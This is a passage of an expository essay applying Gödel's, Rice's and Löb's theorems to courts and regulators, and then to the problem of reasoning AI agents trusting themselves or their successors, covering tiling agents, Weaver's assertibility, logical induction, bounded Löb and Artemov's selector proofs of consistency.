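These objections are decisive against Debray, and against any claim that Gödel's theorem by itself makes law incomplete. They are less effective against Spivack, whose theorem about institutions is a relative of Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem is about procedures, which an organisation can follow without having any axioms. Whether such a theorem applies to an institution depends on whether the institution has a fixed procedure, whether it must answer every claim, whether some claims depend on the verdict, and whether there is a fact that makes the verdict right or wrong. The answers differ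 between a court and a product-safety regulator.

### A court and a toy inspector

Courts follow rules of procedure, but those rules do not determine the verdict, and judges can change how they decide. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it had to follow its own earlier decisions and that only Parliament could correct its mistakes. Rogers and Molzon observe that the House could later have held, without contradiction, that the 1898 decision was itself a mistake. In 1966 the judges announced that they would depart from earlier decisions when it seemed right to do so.

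The diagonal argument needs a case that contains a program for predicting what judges will do, and that does the opposite of what the program predicts. Because judges are physical beings, such a program may be possible in principle, but it would be enormous. Nobody could write it down or include it in an ordinary court case.

A toy inspector is much more like a certifier. Under American rules, a toy for children under three must have no part that fits inside a test cylinder 1.25 inches wide. The inspector follows written instructions, and another inspector should get the same result. Even so, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the inspector from judging every toy correctly, because a toy cannot run the test on itself and then change size.

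Courts come closer than inspectors to having to answer every question. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or obscure is guilty of a denial of justice. But courts manage to answer by giving up exactness. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party who had to prove the claim loses, even if the claim is true. Such a court resembles the certifier that runs a program for 1,000 steps and then rejects it. Courts can also dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction, which leaves the underlying question open. A regulator usually has more freedom, since it can ask the manufacturer for more data and keep the product off the market in the meantime.

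Very few legal claims depend on the verdict, but a famous one from antiquity does. Protagoras taught law to Euathlus, who agreed to pay the fee when he won his first case. Euathlus then took no cases, and Protagoras sued him for the fee. If the court orders Euathlus to pay, he has lost his first case and owes nothing under the contract. If the court finds for Euathlus, he has won and must pay. The claim "Euathlus owes the fee" seems to be true exactly when the court rejects it, just as program e has the property exactly when the certifier rejects e.

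In the Roman writer Aulus Gellius's account, the judges postponed the case to a distant date, which is a form of abstaining. Leibniz later proposed a neater solution, in which the court finds for Euathlus because he had not won any case when Protagoras sued. Protagoras can then sue again and should win, because Euathlus has now won a case. The paradox disappears because each verdict depends only on what Euathlus owed before the court gave it. Courts do this in most disputes, which depend on past facts that a verdict cannot change, such as whether somebody signed a lease.

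Announcing a prediction to the people it concerns can make it false. Suppose a regulator announces each January whether a factory will obey the safety rules that year. If the factory's owner relaxes when the regulator predicts compliance and takes care when it predicts a violation, either prediction will be wrong. This argument resembles the diagonal one, but it does not require programs or a fixed procedure, and it applies however wise the regulator is. The regulator can easily avoid the problem by inspecting the factory during the year instead of making a prediction.

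Spivack writes that a court reviewing its own judgments cannot be guaranteed to catch all its errors, for structural reasons rather than for lack of effort or resources. Courts indeed have no such guarantee, but they usually make mistakes because witnesses lie or misremember, or because evidence is missing. They would make those mistakes even if the truth of a claim never depended on the verdict.

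### Final and infallible

Rice's theorem also assumes that there is a fact for the certifier to get right or wrong. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine state-court convictions, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final".

When the highest court with authority over a contract declares it void, that ruling makes it void between the parties, even if every law professor disagrees with the reasoning. Grimmelmann (2022) points out in *Programming Languages and Law* that lawyers do something similar outside court when they change people's rights and obligations by using the right words in the right way.

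A certifier can easily be perfectly accurate about facts of this kind. Any total certifier C is exact for the property "C approves this program", however poor its verdicts are. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the property is not extensional. C may approve one program and reject another that behaves in exactly the same way.

This is a problem for Rogers and Molzon, who define legal truth as what a court with jurisdiction would decide. On that definition, the highest court cannot be wrong about the law. They could reply that its decision, though true by definition, may still be impossible to derive from the existing rules. But the court settles such a question by deciding it, whereas a mathematician cannot make Goldbach's conjecture true by announcing it.

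Jackson accepted that his court could be wrong. In the same opinion he wrote that a super-Supreme Court, if there were one, would reverse a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts. This makes sense only if there is some standard apart from the verdict. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point by comparing a final court to the scorer in a game. The players cannot appeal against the scorer's ruling, but the scorer is applying a rule to what happened on the field and can get it wrong.

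A guilty verdict therefore makes the defendant guilty in law, but does not make it true that he fired the gun. A regulator's approval makes a heater legal to sell, but the heater may still catch fire. The questions that matter most to the people affected usually do concern an independent fact, so this premise holds.

Finality comes from outside the legal rules. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), President Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to withhold his tapes, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Rogers and Molzon ask who decides such a question, who decides who decides it, and so on. They answer that the Supreme Court has the last word on the constitution because the American polity accepts that it does. By the polity they mean the people and institutions with enough power to keep or replace a constitutional system. The Court is thus a final judge in the sense that its orders end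 disputes, and neither Gödel's theorem nor Rice's prevents that.

### When the claims are about programs

Some institutions could meet all the premises. One example would be a software licensing office that must approve any program that never deletes a user's files without permission, whatever the input, and reject all others. The staff would follow a published manual that leaves nothing to their discretion and always leads to a yes or a no.

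This office is a total certifier, and Rice's argument applies to it without any analogy. It applies even though the staff are human, because Turing modeled his 1936 machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper by fixed rules. Like the firm with the trading program, an applicant can submit a program that applies the manual to its own text and deletes files exactly when the manual approves it, so either verdict is wrong.

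If the staff could use their own judgment, the applicant could not write this program, but the staff could still be wrong about other programs. The office could do better by refusing applications it cannot settle, or by accepting only programs simple enough to check.

The best reply to the critics is therefore that a body that follows written procedures and must rule on arbitrary software is subject to the limits of computation, because it is computing something about programs. This reply is correct, but it covers only a small part of what institutions do.

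Following written procedures is not enough to make an institution subject to the incompleteness theorems. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the Rules as Code initiative, which aims to encode legislation precisely enough for machines to process. If it succeeds, more public offices will follow fixed procedures. But a program that calculates child benefit does only a short calculation from a few facts, such as the parents' income and the number of children. Given correct facts and an unambiguous statute, it can be right about every family, because no family's income depends on what the program is about to decide.

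Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and gambling machines do have to judge software, but rarely *arbitrary* software, because they can demand design documents and reject code they don't understand. Their known failures also tend to have simpler causes. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. The software fooled regulators who relied on the laboratory test, but measurements on the road exposed it.

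## The case that reasoning agents can live with weaker self-trust

An agent that acts only on what it can prove relies on a formal system, so Löb's theorem applies to it directly. No consistent agent of this kind can prove the reflection schema for its own system. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, treat this as a design constraint and ask how much self-trust an agent needs and whether a weaker kind would be enough. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a section on "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself.

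### Smullyan's reasoners

The American logician Raymond Smullyan moved these results from proof to belief in a 1986 paper, *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*. As Ahrenbach (2024) reports in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Smullyan saw "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner who meets four conditions:

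1. She believes every theorem of the logic that describes her.
2. If she believes "if P, then Q" and also believes P, she believes Q.
3. If she believes P, she believes that she believes P. Philosophers call this positive introspection.
4. For any P, there is a sentence L that she takes to be equivalent to "if I believe L, then P".

Conditions 1 to 3 are D1, D2 and D3 with belief in place of proof, and condition 4 replaces the diagonal lemma. Together, the four conditions imply that she believes P whenever she believes "if I believe P, then P".

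For example, an insomniac thinks that only worry keeps her awake, and that she will therefore sleep tonight if she believes she will. She writes on a card, "If I believe what this card says, I will sleep tonight." She reasons that if she believed the card, she would notice that she did, so she would believe she was going to sleep, and therefore would sleep. That is what the card says, so she believes it, notices that she does, and concludes that she will sleep tonight.

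This is harmless, and even useful, because her self-trust about sleep was justified. But the argument works for any P, so a reasoner who believes "if I believe P, then P" for every P will believe everything, including that 0 = 1. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she trusts her belief in P only when she already believes P.

Most people are safe from this because they do not meet all four conditions. They overlook consequences of their beliefs and sometimes believe things without noticing. A computer program that draws conclusions by fixed rules and can read its own text may well meet all four.

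### A successor that reasons in the same way

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether such a program could approve its own replacement. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, "tiling" refers to an agent that builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, in a repeating pattern.

Suppose an agent M₁ controls a reactor, and its goal G is that the reactor never overheats. M₁ reasons in PA with some added axioms about the reactor, and it takes an action only if it can prove in this system that the action will achieve G. It is considering whether to hand control to M₂, a faster agent with the same goal, axioms and proof rule. This should be an easy decision, since both agents have the same standards.

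M₁ can read M₂'s program and prove that M₂ will take an action b only if the system proves "if M₂ does b, then G". But M₁'s own rule requires a proof that G will happen. To get one, M₁ must go from "the system proves that if M₂ does b, then G" to the statement itself, which is an instance of the reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, M₁ can prove that instance only if it can already prove "if M₂ does b, then G".

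M₁ could prove that each action M₂ might take is safe, one by one, but then it would hardly need M₂. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean principle", which holds that a satisfactory theory of trust between agents must allow for cases where one agent cannot predict what the other will do. M₁ therefore needs to trust M₂'s proofs in general, but it can only establish that trust case by case.

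Starting with a stronger system only delays this problem. Suppose M₁'s original system is stage 0 of a tower of reflection schemas like Turing's. An agent that reasons at stage 10 can prove that whatever stage 9 proves is true, so it can approve a successor that reasons at stage 9. That successor can approve one at stage 8. After ten replacements, the current agent reasons at stage 0 and can approve only a successor that uses an even weaker system.

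Starting higher up the tower only delays the end of the chain, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at stage ω, which combines all the finite stages, can approve a successor at stage one billion, but the chain then has at most a billion steps left before it reaches stage 0. This is a strange form of self-improvement, because each agent may be faster than the one before it but trusts less.

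If the system is sound, M₂ will still keep the reactor cool, and anyone who assumes soundness can prove that it will. The difficulty is that M₁'s rule for acting requires a proof that M₁ cannot give.

### Weaver's kinds of trust

The same difficulty arises without a successor. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) starts with an agent M that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A, and describes several situations in which M cannot act although it seems that it should.

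*Naturalistic trust* is trust in another reasoner in the agent's environment. For example, an agent M might build an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own system and reports that it has proved A. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but the report establishes only □A, that A is provable in the system. To conclude A, M has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though M already knows that the proof will pass.

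*Reflective trust* is M's trust in its own ability to prove things. M might have a short proof that A is provable, while the shortest proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write down. M then knows that it could prove A in principle but still may not act.

Weaver points out that the programmers can fix both cases by changing the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, □A permits it too.

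*Reflectively coherent trust* is harder. Suppose the rule requires a proof that every number n has some property. M may have proved that, for each n, the system proves that n has the property, yet be unable to prove the general statement. This happens in the earlier argument about uniform reflection, where the general statement is PA's own consistency. Changing the rule to accept □A does not help, because M has not shown that the general statement is provable. Weaver adds a fourth case, in which M proves "either A is true or A is provable" but cannot prove either half.

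His remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if it has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" and "if A(n) is assertible for every n, then 'for every n, A(n)' is assertible". The converse of the first, "if A is assertible, then A", is not included. A further axiom makes all the system's main axioms assertible.

The system can then prove, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line. The axioms are assertible, and so is any line that follows from assertible lines. Löb's theorem does not apply because the system cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible".

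Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A. In the hard case, M has proved that A(n) is provable for every n. Each A(n) is therefore assertible, which makes the general statement "A(n) holds for every n" assertible too, so M may act.

One drawback is that Weaver has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, since assuming that every sentence either is or is not assertible would let the system prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. A larger drawback is that M now acts on sentences that it has not proved and may never prove. The programmers add the missing step from "assertible" to "true" by hand, in M's rule for acting rather than in its logic.

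That step is safe if the original system is sound, because Weaver proves that the enlarged system then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough. If the original system is PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged system is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. His axioms then imply that every sentence is assertible, so the new rule would permit M to do anything. M cannot establish its own soundness, so someone else has to vouch for it.

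Weaver admits that this does not solve the successor problem, because M₁ must approve all of M₂'s future judgments, not just one. The simplest solution is to forbid M₂ to act and use it only to help look for proofs. If M₂ is allowed to act, he proposes a series of standards. M₁ must prove that G is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), M₂ must prove the same with κ₂, and so on, where each κ is one more than the next. M₂'s standard is then slightly stricter than M₁'s, so M₁ can approve M₂.

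The axioms about the κs are consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and we can satisfy those by starting from a large enough number. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, since whole numbers cannot decrease forever. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. I find this less reassuring than he does, because if κ₁ were a number, however large, the chain of successors would be finite, as it is in the tower of theories.

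### A reasoner that is 99 per cent confident

M₁ could approve M₂ if it only had to be confident. Suppose a program must decide whether to approve a bridge design. It will finish a long calculation tomorrow and is 99% confident that the verdict will be correct, whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". Today it gives a 70% chance that the verdict will be "safe". Its probability today that the bridge is safe is therefore 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

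Approving a safe bridge gains £1 million, and approving an unsafe one loses £20 million. If the verdict is "safe", approval is worth 0.99 × £1 million − 0.01 × £20 million = £0.79 million on average. Unlike an agent that acts only on proof, the program can therefore commit today to following tomorrow's verdict without knowing what the calculation will look like. It can also delete the calculation afterwards and keep only the verdict.

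If each replacement in a chain of successors has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes the final verdict wrong, this kind of trust also weakens as the chain grows. After four replacements, the chance of no fault is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, and approval is still worth £0.17 million on average. After five, the chance is 95.1%, and approval loses money on average. After 69, the chance is below one half. An agent that expects many replacements therefore needs the error rate to fall. If the chance of a fault is 1% at the first replacement and halves each time, the total chance of a fault never exceeds 2%, however long the chain.

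The example assumes that a reasoner can consistently have such confidence in itself. The online post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* defines this confidence as a belief in one's own calibration. A reasoner believes itself calibrated about a claim A if, for every p, the probability it gives A today, assuming it will give A probability p tomorrow, is exactly p. The post relaxes this so that today's conditional probability only has to be within 0.01 of p, and leaves open whether that leads to contradictions.

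The condition requires the reasoner's probability for a claim, given tomorrow's figure for it, to be within one percentage point of that figure. No reasoner can meet this condition for every claim. Let G be the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50%", and suppose the reasoner always gives probabilities in whole percentages. If tomorrow's figure is 30%, G is true, so its probability given that figure is 100%, but the condition allows at most 31%. If tomorrow's figure is 70%, G is false, so its probability given that figure is 0%, but the condition requires at least 69%. Each of the 101 possible figures violates the condition in one of these ways. The reasoner would therefore have to consider every figure impossible, although it must give one of them. The same problem arises even with a margin of 49 percentage points.

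Refusing to believe anything with probability 1 isn't enough to avoid Löb's theorem under this definition of self-trust, though a contributor to the discussion suggests it might be. The example with G shows this, because the reasoner in it need never be certain of any verdict. The problem comes from the sharp line at 50% combined with the reasoner's exact knowledge of which side it is on.

### Probabilistic reflection and logical induction

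A 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, blurs that line. Let ℙ be a function that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about ℙ itself. The *probabilistic reflection principle* is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ("a < ℙ(φ) < b") = 1.

ℙ is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but need not be certain of their exact values. The draft proves that some coherent ℙ has this property.

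Let G be the self-referential sentence "ℙ(G) is below 0.5". If ℙ(G) were below 0.5, ℙ would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If ℙ(G) were above 0.5, ℙ would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so ℙ(G) is exactly 0.5. ℙ assigns probability 1 to the value of ℙ(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any smaller margin around 0.5, but it assigns equal probabilities to the value being just below 0.5 and not being below 0.5.

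This gives up less than it might seem to, since nobody needs to know their own probabilities to infinitely many decimal places. But no program can compute such a ℙ if it also has to respect the axioms of PA. The principle is also about self-knowledge rather than self-trust, since a reasoner can know exactly how confident it is and still have no reason to think that its confidence is justified.

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors came closer to self-trust in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices every day. The prices work like those in a market where traders bet on what PA will prove. The algorithm sets them so that no trader who can calculate its bets quickly makes an unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and his co-authors derive many good properties from this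 one condition, including a self-trust theorem:

𝔼ₙ[φ × I(ℙ_f(n)(φ) > p)] ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ[I(ℙ_f(n)(φ) > p)]

Here 𝔼ₙ is the algorithm's expectation on day n, f(n) is a later day, such as day 2n, and φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The function I is 0 if the probability of φ on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if it is clearly above p, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Both φ and p may change from day to day, provided the changes follow a suitable rule.

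Roughly, the algorithm gives a claim a probability of at least about 99% now, on the assumption that it will later give that claim more than 99%. This is the trust the bridge program needed. The sentence G causes no contradiction, because the algorithm comes to expect its later probability for G to be very close to 0.5, where the blurred function does not give a sharp answer.

However, the theorem holds only in the long run. It guarantees nothing about any particular day, so a reasoner facing an irreversible decision on day 1,000 cannot tell from the theorem whether it is trustworthy yet. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything but toy problems. It matters as a proof that general self-trust is possible for a computable reasoner that knows a good deal of mathematics, which nobody had shown before.

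### Removing positive introspection

Another approach keeps certainty and removes one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach first shows that the usual logics of belief become inconsistent when the reasoner can consider sentences about her own beliefs. The most common of these logics includes positive introspection and an axiom that the reasoner never believes a contradiction. By condition 1, she believes this axiom. She therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", because she believes the "if" part is always false. By Löb's theorem, she then believes a contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

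Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker axiom. In one version, Reasonable Belief, the reasoner believes P only if she does not believe that she fails to know P. In a weaker version, Supported Belief, she believes P only if she does not *know* that she fails to know P. In both logics she can believe that her own beliefs are consistent, but she may believe something without believing that she does. This seems quite realistic for people, but it is more awkward for a program, which can usually look up what it has concluded.

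The logics are less safe than Ahrenbach claims, because they become inconsistent if they can express a sentence N that means "the agent does not know N". Both keep the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P is true" and the rule that she knows every theorem. If she knew N, it would be true, so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know N. That is what N states, so we have proved N in the logic. By the rule, she knows N, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach blocks Löb's theorem in models that contain no sentence like N, yet also insists that a logic for human-like agents must be able to express such sentences. The argument does not apply to belief, because the logics have no axiom that beliefs are true. A repair would have to weaken one of the rules about knowledge.

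### Trust that later arguments can overturn

Mathematicians often have good reason to believe conjectures they cannot prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Their "heuristic estimator" uses a set of arguments to make a best guess at a quantity, and new arguments may change that guess.

For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know nothing about how the primality of x and x + 2 are related, we treat them as independent and estimate that there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. On this estimate, there are infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 gives infinitely many pairs, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. If someone gives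 the estimator this further argument, it should change its answer.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that such an estimator could trust itself. If it is given an argument that a good argument for X exists, it could treat this as a reason to believe X without seeing the good argument, as a doctor might act on hearing that a careful study supports a treatment. They think Löb's theorem does not apply, because the estimator need not give a high probability to the conditional "if there is a good argument for X, then X". It raises its probability for X when it learns that the argument exists, and lowers it again if it learns something to the contrary.

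With this rule, an estimator that accepted ZFC might conclude that ZFC is almost certainly consistent. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that those axioms are consistent. An estimator that trusts that these proofs exist can infer that each finite set is almost certainly consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the estimator could infer that ZFC as a whole is almost certainly consistent. This is the step from "each case is provable" to "all cases are true" that M could not take in Weaver's example of reflectively coherent trust.

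One drawback of the estimator is that no argument settles a question for good. A more serious drawback is that nobody has built such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and they know of none that has all six. They call their discussion of consistency speculative, which is fair because we cannot check whether a rule leads to paradox until we know the other rules.

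### Limits on the length of proofs

Real computers have limited time and memory, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for a single fixed limit on proof length. PA proves "if P has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then P" for every sentence P. This can be proved by checking every text of that length. If one of them is a proof of P, then PA proves P, and if none is, PA proves that none is. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ such texts, so this proof would be very long. Logicians have found much shorter ones, but they still get longer as the limit rises.

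The problem returns when an agent wants one argument that covers every limit on proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a statement p(k) that may depend on k. Suppose the system proves, for all k together, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". Then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The condition is that f(k) grows fast enough to leave room for a proof that mentions the number k, and for a proof that such a proof exists. Writing k takes about as many characters as k has digits. If the system codes proofs efficiently, Critch expects any f that grows faster than the logarithm of k to be enough. The limit f(k) = k easily qualifies.

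So M₁ could approve a successor whose proofs have a fixed maximum length, but M₁'s own proof would get longer as that maximum increased. It could not use one short proof to cover every maximum.

Critch's main example shows that the theorem can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

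FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large, although it can seem that each will wait for the other, find no proof and defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This holds for every k, so by the bounded theorem p(k) has a proof for all large k, and both programs cooperate.

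For both FairBot and the insomniac with her card, a belief helps make itself true, and the agent benefits from Löb's theorem. The reactor is different because M₁'s belief that M₂ will keep the reactor cool does not help cool it.

### Agents that do not act on proof

One objection to the Löbian obstacle is that nobody builds agents like M₁. A large language model generates each word from learned probabilities, without needing a proof that the word is a good choice. Engineers also replace software without proving that the new version is safe. If they test M₂ on 10,000 randomly chosen situations and it handles all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations of that kind is below about 0.03%. Löb's theorem doesn't affect this calculation.

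One reader of *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raises a related objection. An agent that considers replacing its reasoning with random guesses can work out that guessing would lead to bad decisions, so it keeps its reasoning without needing a theorem about its own reliability. The author replies with an example in which the agent chooses between two boxes. To show that reasoning beats guessing, the agent must prove that if its reasoning picks box A, then box A is better. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that box A is better. The reply is correct about an agent that demands proof, but an agent that had seen its reasoning pick the better box in 98 of the last 100 cases could use that record instead.

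Researchers who work on the Löbian obstacle mostly accept that proof is an idealisation, but they reply that agents would still need self-trust without it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that any real agent is part of the world it acts on, and so must reason about itself as one more physical thing. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, describes self-trust as the bottleneck in preventing an agent from modifying itself harmfully. They seem right that agents need self-trust, but Löb's theorem is then only one of several possible reasons why an agent might lack it.

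Recent work has moved to agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when it can. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

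In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible situation, in a single step. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that does not. The two are therefore equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

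In the other version, the agent makes one decision at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and it knows which attempt it is on. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other attempt, red is the better choice, even though pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent might want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no such traps arise, but they criticise their own theorem because the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

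One weaker assumption is, roughly, that the agent loses nothing by leaving a choice to its later self. *Tiling Without Omniscience* allows for errors in this assumption. If the agent misjudges its later choice by some amount, the guarantee weakens by only that amount. But the result gives full trust only if the agent learns to make these errors vanish in all the relevant situations together, and nobody has yet shown that a realistic agent would. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile of Demski as a mentor in its research training programme, describes a newer project that uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

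These theorems also use "trust" in a limited sense. An agent with false beliefs may not try to change them, so it would count as trusting its later self no matter how badly that self performed. If M₁ wrongly believed that 900 degrees was a safe temperature for its reactor, it would pass that belief on to M₂.

A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators* proposes avoiding much of the difficulty by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the system it trains becomes more powerful. The system would then never have to approve a new way of reasoning. This would work only as long as the developers kept the algorithm fixed and the system could not build a successor by other means. Within those limits, the people who chose the algorithm, rather than the agent, would have to decide whether to trust it.

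## The case for certifying outputs one at a time

The agent M₁ could not approve its successor because it would have had to trust proofs it had not yet seen. This problem does not arise for a proof it can inspect. For any particular text p and sentence F, PA proves "if p is a proof of F, then F". The argument is the same as for proofs of limited length, except that there is only one text to check. Artemov (2025) reports in *Non-Compact Proofs* that Gödel noticed this in a 1938 lecture that was not published until 1995.

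Löb's theorem implies that PA usually cannot derive F from the statement that *some* proof of F exists, which is weaker information than a specific proof. So a system that cannot give one guarantee for all its outputs may still give evidence for each of them. Artemov argues that PA can establish its own consistency in this way, and programmers have long used the same approach for more ordinary claims.

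### Consistency as an endless list

Hilbert wanted a consistency proof to contain an operation that turns any derivation into a special form. The proof also had to show that the operation always succeeds and that no derivation in that form ends in a contradiction. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) concludes that Hilbert treated consistency as an endless list of statements: "text 0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "text 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

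Nobody can write out a separate proof for each item on an endless list. Artemov therefore defines a proof of the list as a pair. One part is a *selector*, a computable function s that takes a number n and returns a proof of the nth statement. The other is an ordinary proof in PA that the selector always works:

PA proves: for every x, s(x) is a proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1".

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept proofs of this kind. In the textbook proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they take any two polynomials, calculate the coefficients of the product, and prove the resulting equation. This is a recipe for proving a separate equation for each pair. Artemov thinks that anyone who refuses to count such recipes as proofs in PA must also say that PA cannot establish this fact about polynomials.

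The tower of theories is a simple example if each stage adds an axiom saying that the previous stage is consistent. Any derivation in stage ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some stage n. The consistency of stage n is an axiom of stage n + 1, and hence of stage ω, so stage ω proves that this derivation does not end in a contradiction. In 2021, M. Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this as a proof, within stage ω, that stage ω is consistent. Artemov replied that nothing was. It doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because it never produces the single sentence "stage ω is consistent".

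### The selector for Peano arithmetic

PA has no consistency axioms to draw on, so its selector uses truth instead. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. But for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences up to complexity n, measured roughly by how often they switch between "for every" and "there is". Given a derivation d, the selector builds a proof as follows:

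1. Find an n large enough for every line of d, and write down the formula Trₙ.
2. Prove that the axioms used in d are true according to Trₙ, and that the rules of proof lead only from true lines to true lines.
3. Conclude that every line of d is true according to Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so 0 = 1 is not a line of d.

PA can carry out this argument for any given derivation, and it can also prove that the recipe always produces a correct proof. But it cannot use one value of n for all derivations, because more complex derivations need a more complex truth formula, and proving that the formula works properly takes more of PA's induction axioms.

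Artemov calls a selector proof *compact* if all the individual proofs use axioms from one finite set. For any fixed finite set of its axioms, PA proves that whatever follows from them is true. Gadsby observed that PA can therefore turn a compact selector proof of consistency into an ordinary proof of the usual consistency sentence, "for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1". So Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs of consistency but not the proof above, whose individual proofs need more and more axioms. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends the construction to the set theory ZF and to many stronger systems.

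### Is the usual sentence too strong?

Artemov's case for counting the list, and not the usual sentence, as consistency involves *non-standard models* of PA, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it does not code any finite text. PA can prove the usual consistency sentence only if the sentence holds in all non-standard models, but Hilbert cared only about derivations that somebody could write down.

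The usual sentence is also stronger than the statements on the list. If PA is consistent, it proves every statement on the list, so adding them all as axioms gives nothing new, but adding the usual sentence gives PA₁, which proves more. Artemov therefore calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer that PA cannot prove its consistency because it cannot prove this sentence. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) concludes that mathematicians abandoned Hilbert's programme prematurely.

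This argument would apply equally to every sentence of PA that begins "for every number", including Goldbach's conjecture and the statement that a + b = b + a, because PA can prove such a sentence only if it also holds for the extra elements. Mathematicians don't regard these sentences as stronger than the claims they are meant to express. They read "every number" as "every ordinary number", and on that reading the usual consistency sentence is true exactly when no text is a proof of 0 = 1. The extra elements help explain why PA does not prove the sentence, but they don't show that it is about something other than consistency.

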